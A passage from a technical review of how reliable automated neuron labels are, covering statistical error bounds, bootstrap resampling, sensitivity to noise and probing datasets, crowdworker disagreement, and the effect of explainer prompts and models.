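| Accuracy | all inputs, n | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Label precision | inputs that activate the unit | 500 | 0.10 |
| IoU | inputs that activate the unit, show the concept, or both | 500 to 510 | 0.10 |
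| Label recall | inputs that show the concept | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | ρ(1 − ρ)n | about 10 | 0.73 |

These sample sizes have to be counts, as in the paper's appendix. The summary table instead defines them as fractions of the dataset, which would make r for precision about 10.

The chosen label's precision could be up to 0.21 below that of the best label. For AUROC and recall, the same limit, 2r, is 1.46, which rules nothing out because neither measure can exceed 1. Reducing r for AUROC to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million inputs at this concept frequency.

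Yan and colleagues suggest collecting more data until the effective sample is large enough. For recall and AUROC, one could do this efficiently by adding images of the rare concept, because neither measure depends on how common the concept is. Adding these images would inflate precision, which rises with the concept's base rate.

The number of candidates affects r much less than the number of inputs does, because it appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 1,000 candidates to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words raises r for accuracy from 0.023 to 0.026, while halving r takes four times as many inputs. But real concept sets contain both common and rare concepts, and for recall and AUROC, a guarantee for the whole set can be no better than r for its rarest concept.

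### What the bound assumes

The inputs must be independent draws from the distribution on which the label is meant to hold. Network Dissection computes its IoU over pixels, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same object and so are not independent, which means one cannot use the number of pixels as the sample size m.

The concept set must also be finite and fixed before anyone looks at the data. Free-text labels can meet both conditions. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000¹⁰ ten-word labels, and r for accuracy on 10,000 inputs would still be only about 0.07. But the 2r guarantee fails for free text because the pipeline doesn't compare all the candidates.

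On their project page, Yan and colleagues add that the similarity measure must lie between 0 and 1. CLIP-Dissect's own measure contains logarithms and isn't confined to that range. For this and several other measures that use the full range of activations, they estimated the error by experiment instead of deriving a formula. They used artificial data first, then ImageNet photographs with the output neurons of a ResNet-50. Most errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as r does in the formula above.

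### Two simulations

Artificial data allow a direct check, because the true similarities are known. In their first simulation, Yan and colleagues used one concept and one unit that was active on 5% of inputs. For each dataset size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error.

In one setting, the concept occurred in 5% of inputs, and 60% of those activated the unit. Accuracy had the smallest error, followed by AUROC, then by precision, recall and IoU, which had similar errors. In the other setting, the concept occurred in one input in 1,000, and 90% of those activated the unit. Accuracy again had the smallest error, but AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU, as the formulas predict.

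A measure can have a small error and still be unsuitable for choosing labels. In the rare setting, the label agrees with the unit on 95.08% of inputs. A label that fits no input would agree on 95%, because the unit is usually inactive. The difference of 0.08 percentage points is far smaller than the r of 2.3 points in the example above, so comparing accuracy would not distinguish the two labels. Precision has a similar problem. Its true value here is 1.8%, and an estimate from 10,000 inputs would typically fall within about 1.2 points of that, an error of up to two-thirds of the true value.

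The second simulation tested the choice among 1,000 candidates whose frequencies ranged from one in 10,000 to one in ten and whose overlap with the unit was random. For each dataset, Yan and colleagues picked the candidate with the highest estimated similarity and calculated how far its true similarity fell below that of the best candidate. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of this shortfall shrank roughly as 1/√n for every measure. It was smallest for accuracy, followed by AUROC.

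The simulation supports the predicted rate, but under favourable conditions. Its inputs are independent draws, and its concepts are related only through their overlap with the unit. Real concept sets include concepts that tend to appear together, such as "car", "wheel" and "road". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores such relations and could be tighter for particular concept sets.

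They also show the effect on real labels, though only with a few examples. CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" as the number of ImageNet images varied from 100 to 50,000.

### Resampling the probing dataset

The bound limits how much worse the chosen label can be, but it doesn't identify the labels that might have taken its place. To find these, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by resampling the one at hand. Their procedure works with any labelling method:

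1. Draw as many inputs as the probing dataset contains, at random and with replacement. Some inputs then occur several times, and about 37% don't occur at all.
2. Run the labelling method on this resample and record the label.
3. Repeat until there are K = 100 labels, and count each as one vote.
4. Sort the labels by votes and add them to a set, starting from the top, until the set has at least 95 votes.

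If "bird" got 70 votes, "feather" 20, "beak" 6 and "sky" 4, the set would contain "bird", "feather" and "beak". A label with six or more votes is always in the set, because at most five votes can be left out.

Resampling adds only modest computation because the network needs to process each input only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-base, a more recent image network, computing the activations took 212 seconds. With the 1,198 Broden concepts as candidates, the 100 resamples took 65 seconds more. With 20,000 words as candidates, they took 349 seconds, longer than computing the activations.

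On a ResNet-50, the most frequent Network Dissection label received 79.2% of the votes on average, and the most frequent CLIP-Dissect label 66.9%. Put differently, rerunning Network Dissection on a resample of the same images gave a neuron a different label about one time in five. Yan and colleagues also report how many labels it takes to cover 90% of the runs, and they repeated both measurements on ConvNeXt-base and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

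| Network | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Labels to cover 90%, Network Dissection | Labels to cover 90%, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

On the ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which produced abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a label that Network Dissection had missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of a concept within the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection also uses location on ConvNeXt-base, where it is much less stable than CLIP-Dissect. To find out how stable a label is, a user therefore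 has to run the procedure on the network in question.

### Whether the set contains the right label

The votes measure how often the method gives the same label when the mix of inputs changes, so 79% of the votes does not mean a 79% chance that the label is correct. Yan and colleagues nevertheless derive a guarantee that the set S contains the right concept c*, if certain premises hold.

The first premise is that the correct concept, c*, is among the candidates. If the neuron responds to markings specific to one hospital and the concept set contains only medical findings, resampling cannot produce the right label. A polysemantic unit may have no single correct concept.

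They also assume that c* beats every other candidate by a margin Δ in true similarity. From this margin they calculate p, an upper limit on the probability that a single run chooses the wrong label, by setting r(p/|C|) equal to Δ/2. With the formula for r, this gives

p = 2|C| · e^(−mΔ²/2)

With accuracy, 1,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs, a margin of 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.007, and a margin of 0.04 gives p ≈ 0.67. Below about 0.039, p exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. With precision and 500 activating inputs, the right label must beat all the others by at least 0.17 to keep p below 1. Near-synonyms such as "sea" and "water" will rarely differ by that much. The procedure may still handle them in practice, since the votes will probably split and both words may enter the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Users also can't calculate p, because Δ depends on the true similarities,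 which are unknown.

The third premise is that the 100 runs are independent, which the proof needs in order to combine them using the binomial distribution. They are not independent, because they all resample the same probing dataset. Suppose the right concept occurs in one input in 10,000 and the probing dataset has 10,000 inputs. There is then about a 37% chance that the dataset contains no example of the concept. If so, no resample contains one either, and all 100 runs fail. If each run used a fresh dataset, 95 or more failures would practically never happen.

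Bias in the dataset has the same effect. If nearly all the X-rays with lung opacity come from one hospital, "lung opacity" may get all 100 votes for a neuron that responds to that hospital's markings.

The formula for the guarantee also contains an error. In the version that Yan and colleagues posted in December 2025, the main text gives

P(c* ∈ S) ≥ Σ (K choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k(S) − 1

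where k(S) is the number of votes in the set. A direct derivation gives a different upper limit. If c* is not in S, every vote in S went to some other label, so at least k(S) runs missed c*. With 100 runs and the threshold of 95, that means at least 95 misses. The probability that c* is in the set is therefore at least the probability of 94 or fewer misses, and the sum should run from i = 0 to k(S) − 1.

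For p = 0.05 and a set with exactly 95 votes, the published sum stops at i = 4 and gives 0.44, while the corrected sum runs to i = 94 and is practically 1. If one label gets all 100 votes, the published sum has no terms, so it gives no guarantee, even though this is the most stable result possible. The proof in the appendix also swaps p and 1 − p, which makes the sum close to zero for small p.

With these slips corrected, the premises give a stronger guarantee, but it is suspiciously strong. Even if each run chose the wrong label 90% of the time, the corrected formula would give a 94% probability that the set contains the right one, because about ten of the 100 runs would be right and six votes are enough. This result depends almost entirely on the runs being independent, and resamples of one dataset are not independent in the required sense. A set with several unrelated labels is still good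 evidence that the label is uncertain, but a set with only one label rules out little more than an accident in the mix of inputs.

### Slightly noisy images

Resampling changes how often each input occurs but not the inputs themselves. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) changed the probing images slightly by adding random noise, then relabelled the neurons of VGG16, an older network that classifies scenes. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a method that writes a short description of the image regions that activate a neuron most.

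Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, did not visibly change the images. In the last convolutional layer, it changed 17.6% of the Network Dissection labels and 41.8% of the MILAN descriptions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changed 0.8% and 18.4%, respectively. Adding the stronger noise to only a fifth of the images changed 4.5% of the Network Dissection labels and 16.2% of the MILAN descriptions.

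Srivastava and colleagues counted changes differently for the two methods. For Network Dissection, they counted any change of word, even to a near-synonym. Because MILAN's descriptions vary more freely, the researchers compared the old and new descriptions with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and counted a change if the score was at most 0.642. They chose this cut-off by reading 500 pairs of descriptions and balancing false changes against missed ones. The figures therefore don't show that MILAN is more than twice as sensitive as Network Dissection.

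Labels in earlier layers changed less. The strongest noise changed 6.1% of the Network Dissection labels in the last layer of VGG16's fourth block and 0.8% in the last layer of its third. This could be because later layers respond to more complex patterns, or because small disturbances grow as they pass through the network. If disturbances grow, the neuron behaves differently on noisy images, and a new label may correctly describe that behaviour.

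For comparison, resampling alone changed the Network Dissection labels of ResNet-50 neurons about 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that many of the labels that changed under noise had originally scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

### Another probing dataset

Replacing the whole dataset has a larger effect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 scene classifier, once with annotated photographs from ADE20K and once with those from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, which Network Dissection normally uses as a whole. In the layer they examined, 123 neurons passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets, and 60 of these received very different labels.

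| Neuron | ADE20K label (IoU) | Pascal label (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two rows as similar and the other four as very different. The total number of very different pairs depends on such judgements. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) gives 69 instead of 60, and lists "car" and "bus" as very different. By either count, about half of the neurons got a clearly different label. Resampling changed fewer labels on the ResNet-50, even though any change of word counted as a different label there.

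A neuron's two labels may differ because the neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses could get either label, and both would be partly right. The supplement rejects this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 with both of their labels. But that count could be too low. Nine of the neurons have the Pascal label "bus", and the supplement gives all nine an IoU of exactly 0 with "bus" on ADE20K. ADE20K's name for a bus is "autobus", so the zeros probably come from looking up a name that ADE20K doesn't use.

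A difference in names can't explain the label "tent", though. On ADE20K, "autobus" was also a candidate for neuron 257, but "tent" had the highest IoU, at only 0.042. The neuron's IoU with buses must therefore have been below 0.042 on ADE20K, compared with 0.279 on Pascal.

Much of this drop could come from Network Dissection's threshold, which counts the top 0.5% of activations as active on any dataset. If buses fill 0.5% of the image area, a perfect bus detector can reach an IoU of 1. If they fill only 0.02%, the other 0.48% of the image area counted as active must lie on something else, and even a perfect detector reaches only 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. A neuron that responds to buses can then get the label of whatever it responds to next most strongly, such as tents. The label depends on how common each concept is in the dataset, even if the neuron's response to any given image stays the same.

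Base rates differ between the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. The scenes also differ, since Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of using a different concept list, because the images and the list changed together. Running both lists on the same images would have isolated the effect of the list.

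Even a concept that both datasets annotate may not mean the same thing in each. For each of 32 such concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each dataset to detect the concept from the network's activations. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two classifiers' weights for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This is weaker evidence than the changed labels, because when many neurons carry overlapping information, very different weights can separate the same images equally well.

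Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the data on which the network was trained. In the supplement, they measure this resemblance by retraining only the network's final layer on the probing images, with the network's original predictions as the targets, and checking how often the new layer reproduces them. It reproduced 75.7% of the predictions for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal, so ADE20K is closer to the training data, but not very close.

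The training data may be the wrong standard for choosing probing inputs if the label will be used on other data. The guarantee of Yan and colleagues applies to the distribution from which the probing inputs were drawn. A hospital that wants to know what a neuron responds to in its own X-rays would therefore need to probe it with X-rays of its own patients, even if the network was trained on X-rays from elsewhere.

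## Disagreement among the people and models that judge labels

The annotators, crowdworkers and models that decide which inputs show a concept often disagree with each other.

Raters may disagree because one of them is careless or mistaken, because they use different words for the same concept, or because the unit responds to several things and each rater names a different one.

### How to tell the causes apart

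Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to judge neuron labels. In *Beyond Top Activations*, they report that one neuron in a ResNet-50 activates on both trains and invertebrates.

If a rater is careless, their description will fit few of the images, and they will probably also disagree with everyone else about other neurons. More careful raters or a vote among many should remove most of this disagreement.

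If one person writes "trains" and another writes "railway carriages", only the wording differs. Each would pick nearly the same images if asked which ones fit the other's description.

If one person labels a neuron "trains" and another labels it "insects", both may be right about some of the images that activate it. Everyone would agree on which images show trains and which show insects, but the two sets would hardly overlap. Asking more people wouldn't lead to a single answer, and a majority vote would discard half of a correct description.

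Descriptions alone can't separate these cases. One also needs yes-or-no judgements about which images fit each description.

### Three descriptions of every unit

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units to train MILAN, the method whose labels often changed when the images were slightly noisy. The units came from seven networks: two versions each of AlexNet, ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN, and one vision transformer, DINO. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described each unit.

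The workers saw the 15 images that activate the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and had to summarise everything inside those regions in one sentence. They were told that the regions might show one thing or several. Only workers with an acceptance rate of at least 95% could take part, and they first had to choose the best description for two test neurons. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents.

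The average agreement between workers, measured with BERTScore, was low in every network:

| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINO | 0.23 | – |

For one AlexNet unit, the workers wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". These differ mainly in wording and detail. For one ResNet152 unit, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". This unit may respond to several separate things, or it may respond to anything long and thin, in which case "brown snakes" describes only some of the images. Testing the unit on ribbons or pencils would help decide between these possibilities, since only "long, thin objects" covers them.

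### What BERTScore can show

BERTScore compares the words of two texts. A language model gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. The method pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, once in each direction. The score is the harmonic mean of the two averages. Researchers often rescale it so that unrelated sentences score about 0, and the low values in the table suggest that these scores were rescaled.

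BERTScore gives some credit for synonyms, so "sea" and "ocean" don't count as a complete disagreement. But words for alternatives, such as colors, also have similar vectors, so "red objects" and "blue objects" can score well although they describe different images. "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" can score badly even if both fit every image the workers saw. The score doesn't take the images into account, so an average of 0.21 could result from any of the three causes.

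MILAN's descriptions agreed with human descriptions more than the human descriptions agreed with each other. MILAN's BERTScores were between 0.31 and 0.38 on four classifiers that Hernandez and colleagues left out of its training. This doesn't show that MILAN describes units better than people do, because short, common phrases may overlap more with whatever a person writes. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for people's, and used about 1,000 different words, against 4,600. The scores for MILAN and for people may also have been computed differently. BERTScore's software keeps the best match when a text has several references, which would favour MILAN if its descriptions were compared with all three human ones.

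### What rater errors do to a perfect label

Yes-or-no judgements avoid the problem of wording. Raters see a label and some images and mark the images that show the concept. If the label is good, their marks should correlate strongly with the unit's activations. Rater errors lower this correlation, especially for rare concepts.

Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 images (2%) show a concept, and that the unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those images and 0 on all others. The label is perfect. The raters mark 90% of the images that show the concept (their sensitivity) and correctly leave 95% of the others unmarked (their specificity). They therefore mark 180 of the 200 images with the concept, but also 490 of the 9,800 without it. About 73% of their marks are wrong, and the correlation is

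(0.018 − 0.02 · 0.067) / √(0.02 · 0.98 · 0.067 · 0.933) ≈ 0.48

Here 0.018 is the share of images that are both active and marked, and 0.067 is the share that are marked at all.

For an imperfect label, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the same factor, 0.48, as long as the raters' errors don't depend on the activation. The factor depends on how common the concept is, and with the same raters it is 0.82 for a concept in 20% of images. A label for the rare concept with a true correlation of 0.9 would score 0.43, below the 0.49 for a label for the common concept with a true correlation of 0.6. Comparisons based on raw ratings therefore put methods that produce narrow labels at a disadvantage.

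A majority vote among three such raters would raise the perfect label's score from 0.48 to 0.84 if their errors are independent. If all three misunderstand the label in the same way, the score would stay at 0.48.

Two of the raters in this example would agree on 90% of the images, but raters who each mark few images would agree on most images by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement above chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), would therefore be only 0.23.

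### How often crowdworkers err

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often Mechanical Turk workers made mistakes, using ten ResNet-50 neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. They used ImageNet's class labels as the truth and chose classes that seemed relatively unambiguous. The workers were still wrong in about 23% of their judgements. They had high approval rates from earlier tasks, but spent only about 15 seconds on a task with 15 images.

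If workers erred this often both on images with the concept and on images without it, a perfect label for a concept that appears in 2% of images would score only 0.18. The real effect is probably smaller, since people make fewer mistakes on images that obviously lack the concept.

Much of the disagreement in this test came from the workers who rated the images. Their kappa was 0.395, while three of the researchers, who rated 150 images for each of the same ten neurons, reached 0.774. In the main study, which used labels for hidden neurons, the workers' kappa fell to 0.274 for the ResNet-50 and 0.191 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Vague labels probably explain part of the drop, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one method sometimes produced and which gives a rater nothing to look for. But kappa also falls when fewer of the images show the concept.

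If every rater erred independently on 23% of images, whether or not the concept was present, kappa could be at most (1 − 2 · 0.23)² ≈ 0.29. The observed kappa was 0.395, so the workers probably made some of the same mistakes, or made one kind of mistake much more often than the other. Shared mistakes are a problem for any method that treats several ratings as independent evidence.

### Choosing which images to show

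The easiest way to use raters is to show them only the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. This has the same weakness as writing labels from those images. If the images all show dogs, the raters will accept "dog", "animal" and "living thing".

Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation over the whole probing dataset. Having people check all 50,000 images for a single label would cost about $600, so they need a sample. A random sample usually misses rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 180 images will include no examples about 84% of the time.

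Their solution is importance sampling, which draws the images that matter most to the result more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is the average, over all images, of the standardised activation ā times the standardised presence of the concept c̄. The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the size of this product:

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, the magnitude of c̄ is about 1,000 times larger for an image that shows the concept than for one that doesn't, so a few images largely determine the correlation.

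Nobody knows c̄ before the raters have done their work. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore estimate it with SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, measures how well an image fits a text. They draw from a mixture:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

where p gives every image the same chance. Each image that they draw counts with weight p(x)/q(x), so an image that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. Because of the uniform part, every image can be drawn and no weight exceeds 5, even where SigLIP is badly wrong.

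Oikarinen and colleagues report that importance sampling reduces the number of images needed for a given accuracy about 13-fold, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the labelled concept. They tested this on 2,048 neurons in a simulation with 180 images per neuron and no rater errors. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.99), importance sampling reduced the average relative error of the correlation from 68% to 9%. For the 217 neurons with an AUC below 0.6, the error was 27% with or without importance sampling.

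### Combining the ratings

With three raters per image, a majority vote treats two marks the same as three. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. Let π be the probability, before any ratings, that the image shows the concept, and let η be the raters' error rate. If k out of m raters mark the image, the probability that it shows the concept is

P = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

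In one version, π is 0.05 for every image. With η = 0.23 and three raters, the probability is 0.1% if no rater marks the image, 1.5% if one does, 15% if two do and 66% if all three do. The correlation then uses these probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

In the other version, SigLIP sets π separately for each image. If SigLIP puts π at 0.5, two marks out of three raise the probability to 77%. If it puts π at 0.001, even three marks raise it to only 3.6%. A confident estimate from SigLIP can therefore outweigh three people who agree, so the result is no longer a purely human judgement.

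The formula assumes that raters make errors independently, which the kappa of 0.395 makes doubtful. When several raters make the same mistake, three marks are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The researchers also tried a model in which the error rate varies between images, but its results were slightly less accurate.

Combining ratings in this way reduces the number needed about threefold, and adding importance sampling brings the total reduction to about 40-fold. The main study used 180 images and three raters for each label. At $0.004 per rating, judging one label cost $2.16, and judging 1,000 cost $2,160. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

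In the test against ImageNet labels, the estimated correlation for a neuron at this budget was still off by about 25% with the fixed π and about 20% with SigLIP's. Errors of this size partly cancel out in an average over 100 neurons, but they make it hard to tell which of two similar labels for one neuron is better.

### Which labelling methods did best

The study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose a concept from a list, while Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and MAIA use language models to write free-form labels. The table gives the average correlations from the raters with fixed π, from the raters combined with SigLIP, and from SigLIP alone. The SigLIP-only correlations come from a separate automated test, which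 covered every neuron in the layer for all methods except MAIA.

| Method | ResNet-50: raters | Raters and SigLIP | SigLIP alone | ViT-B/16: raters | Raters and SigLIP | SigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.241 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.134 |
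| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because it is the only one of the five methods meant to explain the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models focus on the strongest activations, so their labels are too specific, and they also vary more in quality.

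Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because this version uses SigLIP to find its labels and a test that also relies on SigLIP may favour it. On the vision transformer, adding SigLIP to the ratings multiplied its score by 2.4, compared with 1.7 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.3 for DnD. With the raters alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). The significance test treated the two methods' scores as independent samples, although both methods had labelled the same neurons. A paired test might have detected a smaller difference.

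A test without raters gives Linear Explanations some independent support. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons picked using labels from Linear Explanations did best on all three collections, with average AUCs of 0.787, 0.746 and 0.727. Those picked using CLIP-Dissect labels averaged 0.763, 0.727 and 0.726, practically equal on the third collection.

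The order of the other methods is even less certain. On the vision transformer, the raters alone put DnD third, INVERT fourth and MAIA last. Adding SigLIP reversed these three places, giving the same order as SigLIP by itself. The raters' scores for these three methods differ by about their standard errors, so the raters hardly contradict SigLIP's order, but they don't confirm it either. An earlier version of the study, with two raters and 90 images per label, also had Linear Explanations first and CLIP-Dissect second on average over both networks, but MAIA was third instead of last.

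Crowdworkers may also prefer simple labels. The instructions told them to look up unfamiliar terms, such as "ground beetle", with an image search, but few people can do this if they spend only a second on each image. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest hiring experts as raters for labels that require expert knowledge.

### Models as raters

Replacing people with a model would make ratings almost free. In the test against ImageNet labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as a purely human evaluation with 800 ratings per label. The main study collected 540 ratings per label, so by this standard its purely human scores were less accurate than SigLIP's.

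But the test used ImageNet classes chosen for being clear, which a model trained on images and captions should be good at recognising. Labels for hidden units, such as "long, thin objects", can be much harder to apply. SigLIP was hardly better than guessing on the concepts of the 217 neurons with an AUC below 0.6, which made up 11% of the neurons in the simulation. Asking the same model several times would not help, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

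For text, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* made a narrower comparison, checking GPT-3.5's test sentences by hand. The share of valid sentences is weak evidence of how well a model would detect a rare concept in ordinary text, where even a model that always answers "no" would nearly always agree with people. A useful comparison would report sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the number of texts and human raters.

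*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) argues that when a language model's predictions determine the score, it is hard to separate how interpretable a unit is from the quality of the label and the scorer. This problem would remain even if the model agreed perfectly with people. For example, if a neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, the label "trains" would get a poor score even from a flawless rater, and the score alone wouldn't reveal whether a better label exists.

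## Sensitivity to the prompt, the examples shown and the explainer model

An explainer can write different labels for the same unit even when the network, the probing dataset and the unit's activations stay the same. Researchers often call this prompt sensitivity, but the term covers several separate choices:

- the instruction, which tells the explainer what kind of description to write
- the format and number of the examples
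- the evidence, which may be inputs that activate the unit or changes that the unit causes in the network's output
- the explainer model itself

Even with the same prompt, a second run may produce a different label, because a language model usually picks each next word at random according to a list of probabilities.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two labels for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. GPT-5 wrote "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" An explainer that He and colleagues had trained described film titles that include the word "Hates". They had a language model write a sentence to fit each label. The sentence for the film-title label, which listed films such as "The Dog Hates Mondays", activated the feature at 12.4, well above the previously recorded maximum of 3.0. The sentence for the verb label, about an analyst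 who "checks the figures" and "signs the report", did not activate it at all. The film-title label looks better, though one sentence per label is a weak test. We also can't tell whether the explainer model or the evidence it was given mattered, because the two explainers differed in both.

### The same text in two formats

Two formats are common for showing activating text to an explainer. One lists every token in a column with its activation beside it, so "he was over the moon" becomes "he" 0, "was" 0, "over" 5, "the" 6, "moon" 9. The other, which Paulo and colleagues used, keeps the sentence whole, marks "over the moon" and lists its three activations underneath. This is easier to read than the column, which breaks up the sentence, but it omits the zeros.

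The number of examples usually changes along with the format. When Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) combined examples with other evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, they used the five sentences with the highest activations, to match existing practice. Paulo and colleagues use 40 snippets by default. If a column of five examples and 20 passages of marked text led to different labels, it would be unclear whether the format or the number was responsible.

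Paulo and colleagues changed one thing at a time within the marked-text format. They used more than 500 features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels, except where the table names another explainer, and also scored them. These are the median accuracies:

| What changed | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Default (40 examples, activations listed) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| No activations listed | 0.75 | 0.73 |
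| Explainer told to reason step by step | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Only the strongest examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person as explainer (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

None of the changes to the prompt moved a median by more than 0.03. Using 40 examples instead of 10 helped a little, and using 60 did not help further. Differences of 0.01 probably mean nothing, because two of the paper's tables give different medians, 0.67 and 0.68, for what appears to be the same default set-up. Those medians are for a third score, which is based on how similar a label's text is to each snippet.

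Paulo and colleagues did not test one choice in the instruction. The explainer should give a short description, must not list possible interpretations, and may ignore examples that seem uninformative. This is reasonable for a feature with one meaning. But if a unit responds to both trains and insects, an explainer that follows the instruction may omit one, even if the examples include both.

### Which examples the explainer reads

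Single labels can change a lot even when the median is stable, because gains and losses across many features partly cancel. For instance, drawing examples from the whole range of activations greatly improved the label of Paulo and colleagues' buffer feature but spoiled the label of their food feature.

On average, drawing examples from the whole range of activations raised fuzzing accuracy from 0.73 to about 0.77 and detection accuracy from 0.72 to 0.74. Labels based on the strongest examples tended to be narrow. They were better at excluding snippets that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the snippets that activate it weakly. The test favours the wider selection because the activating snippets in the test also range evenly from weak to strong. A test on only the strongest activations would not have shown that the narrow labels miss weak ones.

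The score based on text similarity gave the opposite order, with 0.70 for the strongest examples and 0.66 for a random selection. Labels from the strongest examples tend to name a concrete topic, which may make their wording more similar to that of the snippets. The best way to choose examples therefore also depends on which score is used.

### Stronger explainers

In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B did about equally well, and people did no better on fuzzing or detection. Only the much smaller Llama 8B did clearly worse. The researchers suggest that Claude might have done better with a prompt designed for it, since they had developed their prompt with Llama 70B.

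Even the drop for Llama 8B is hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues compare models as scorers in a separate table, where the medians and quartiles for Llama 8B are identical to those for Llama 8B as explainer, on both fuzzing and detection. This may be a coincidence, or the two tables may report the same experiment, in which case the drop can't be attributed to the explainer alone.

More recent explainers made a larger difference in a stricter test. He and colleagues took labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and their descriptions. Its default labels were by GPT-4o mini, and it also had labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A language model wrote new texts to fit each label. The generative accuracy is the share of these texts that activated the feature. They tested two layers of each network, and the table gives both results in per cent:

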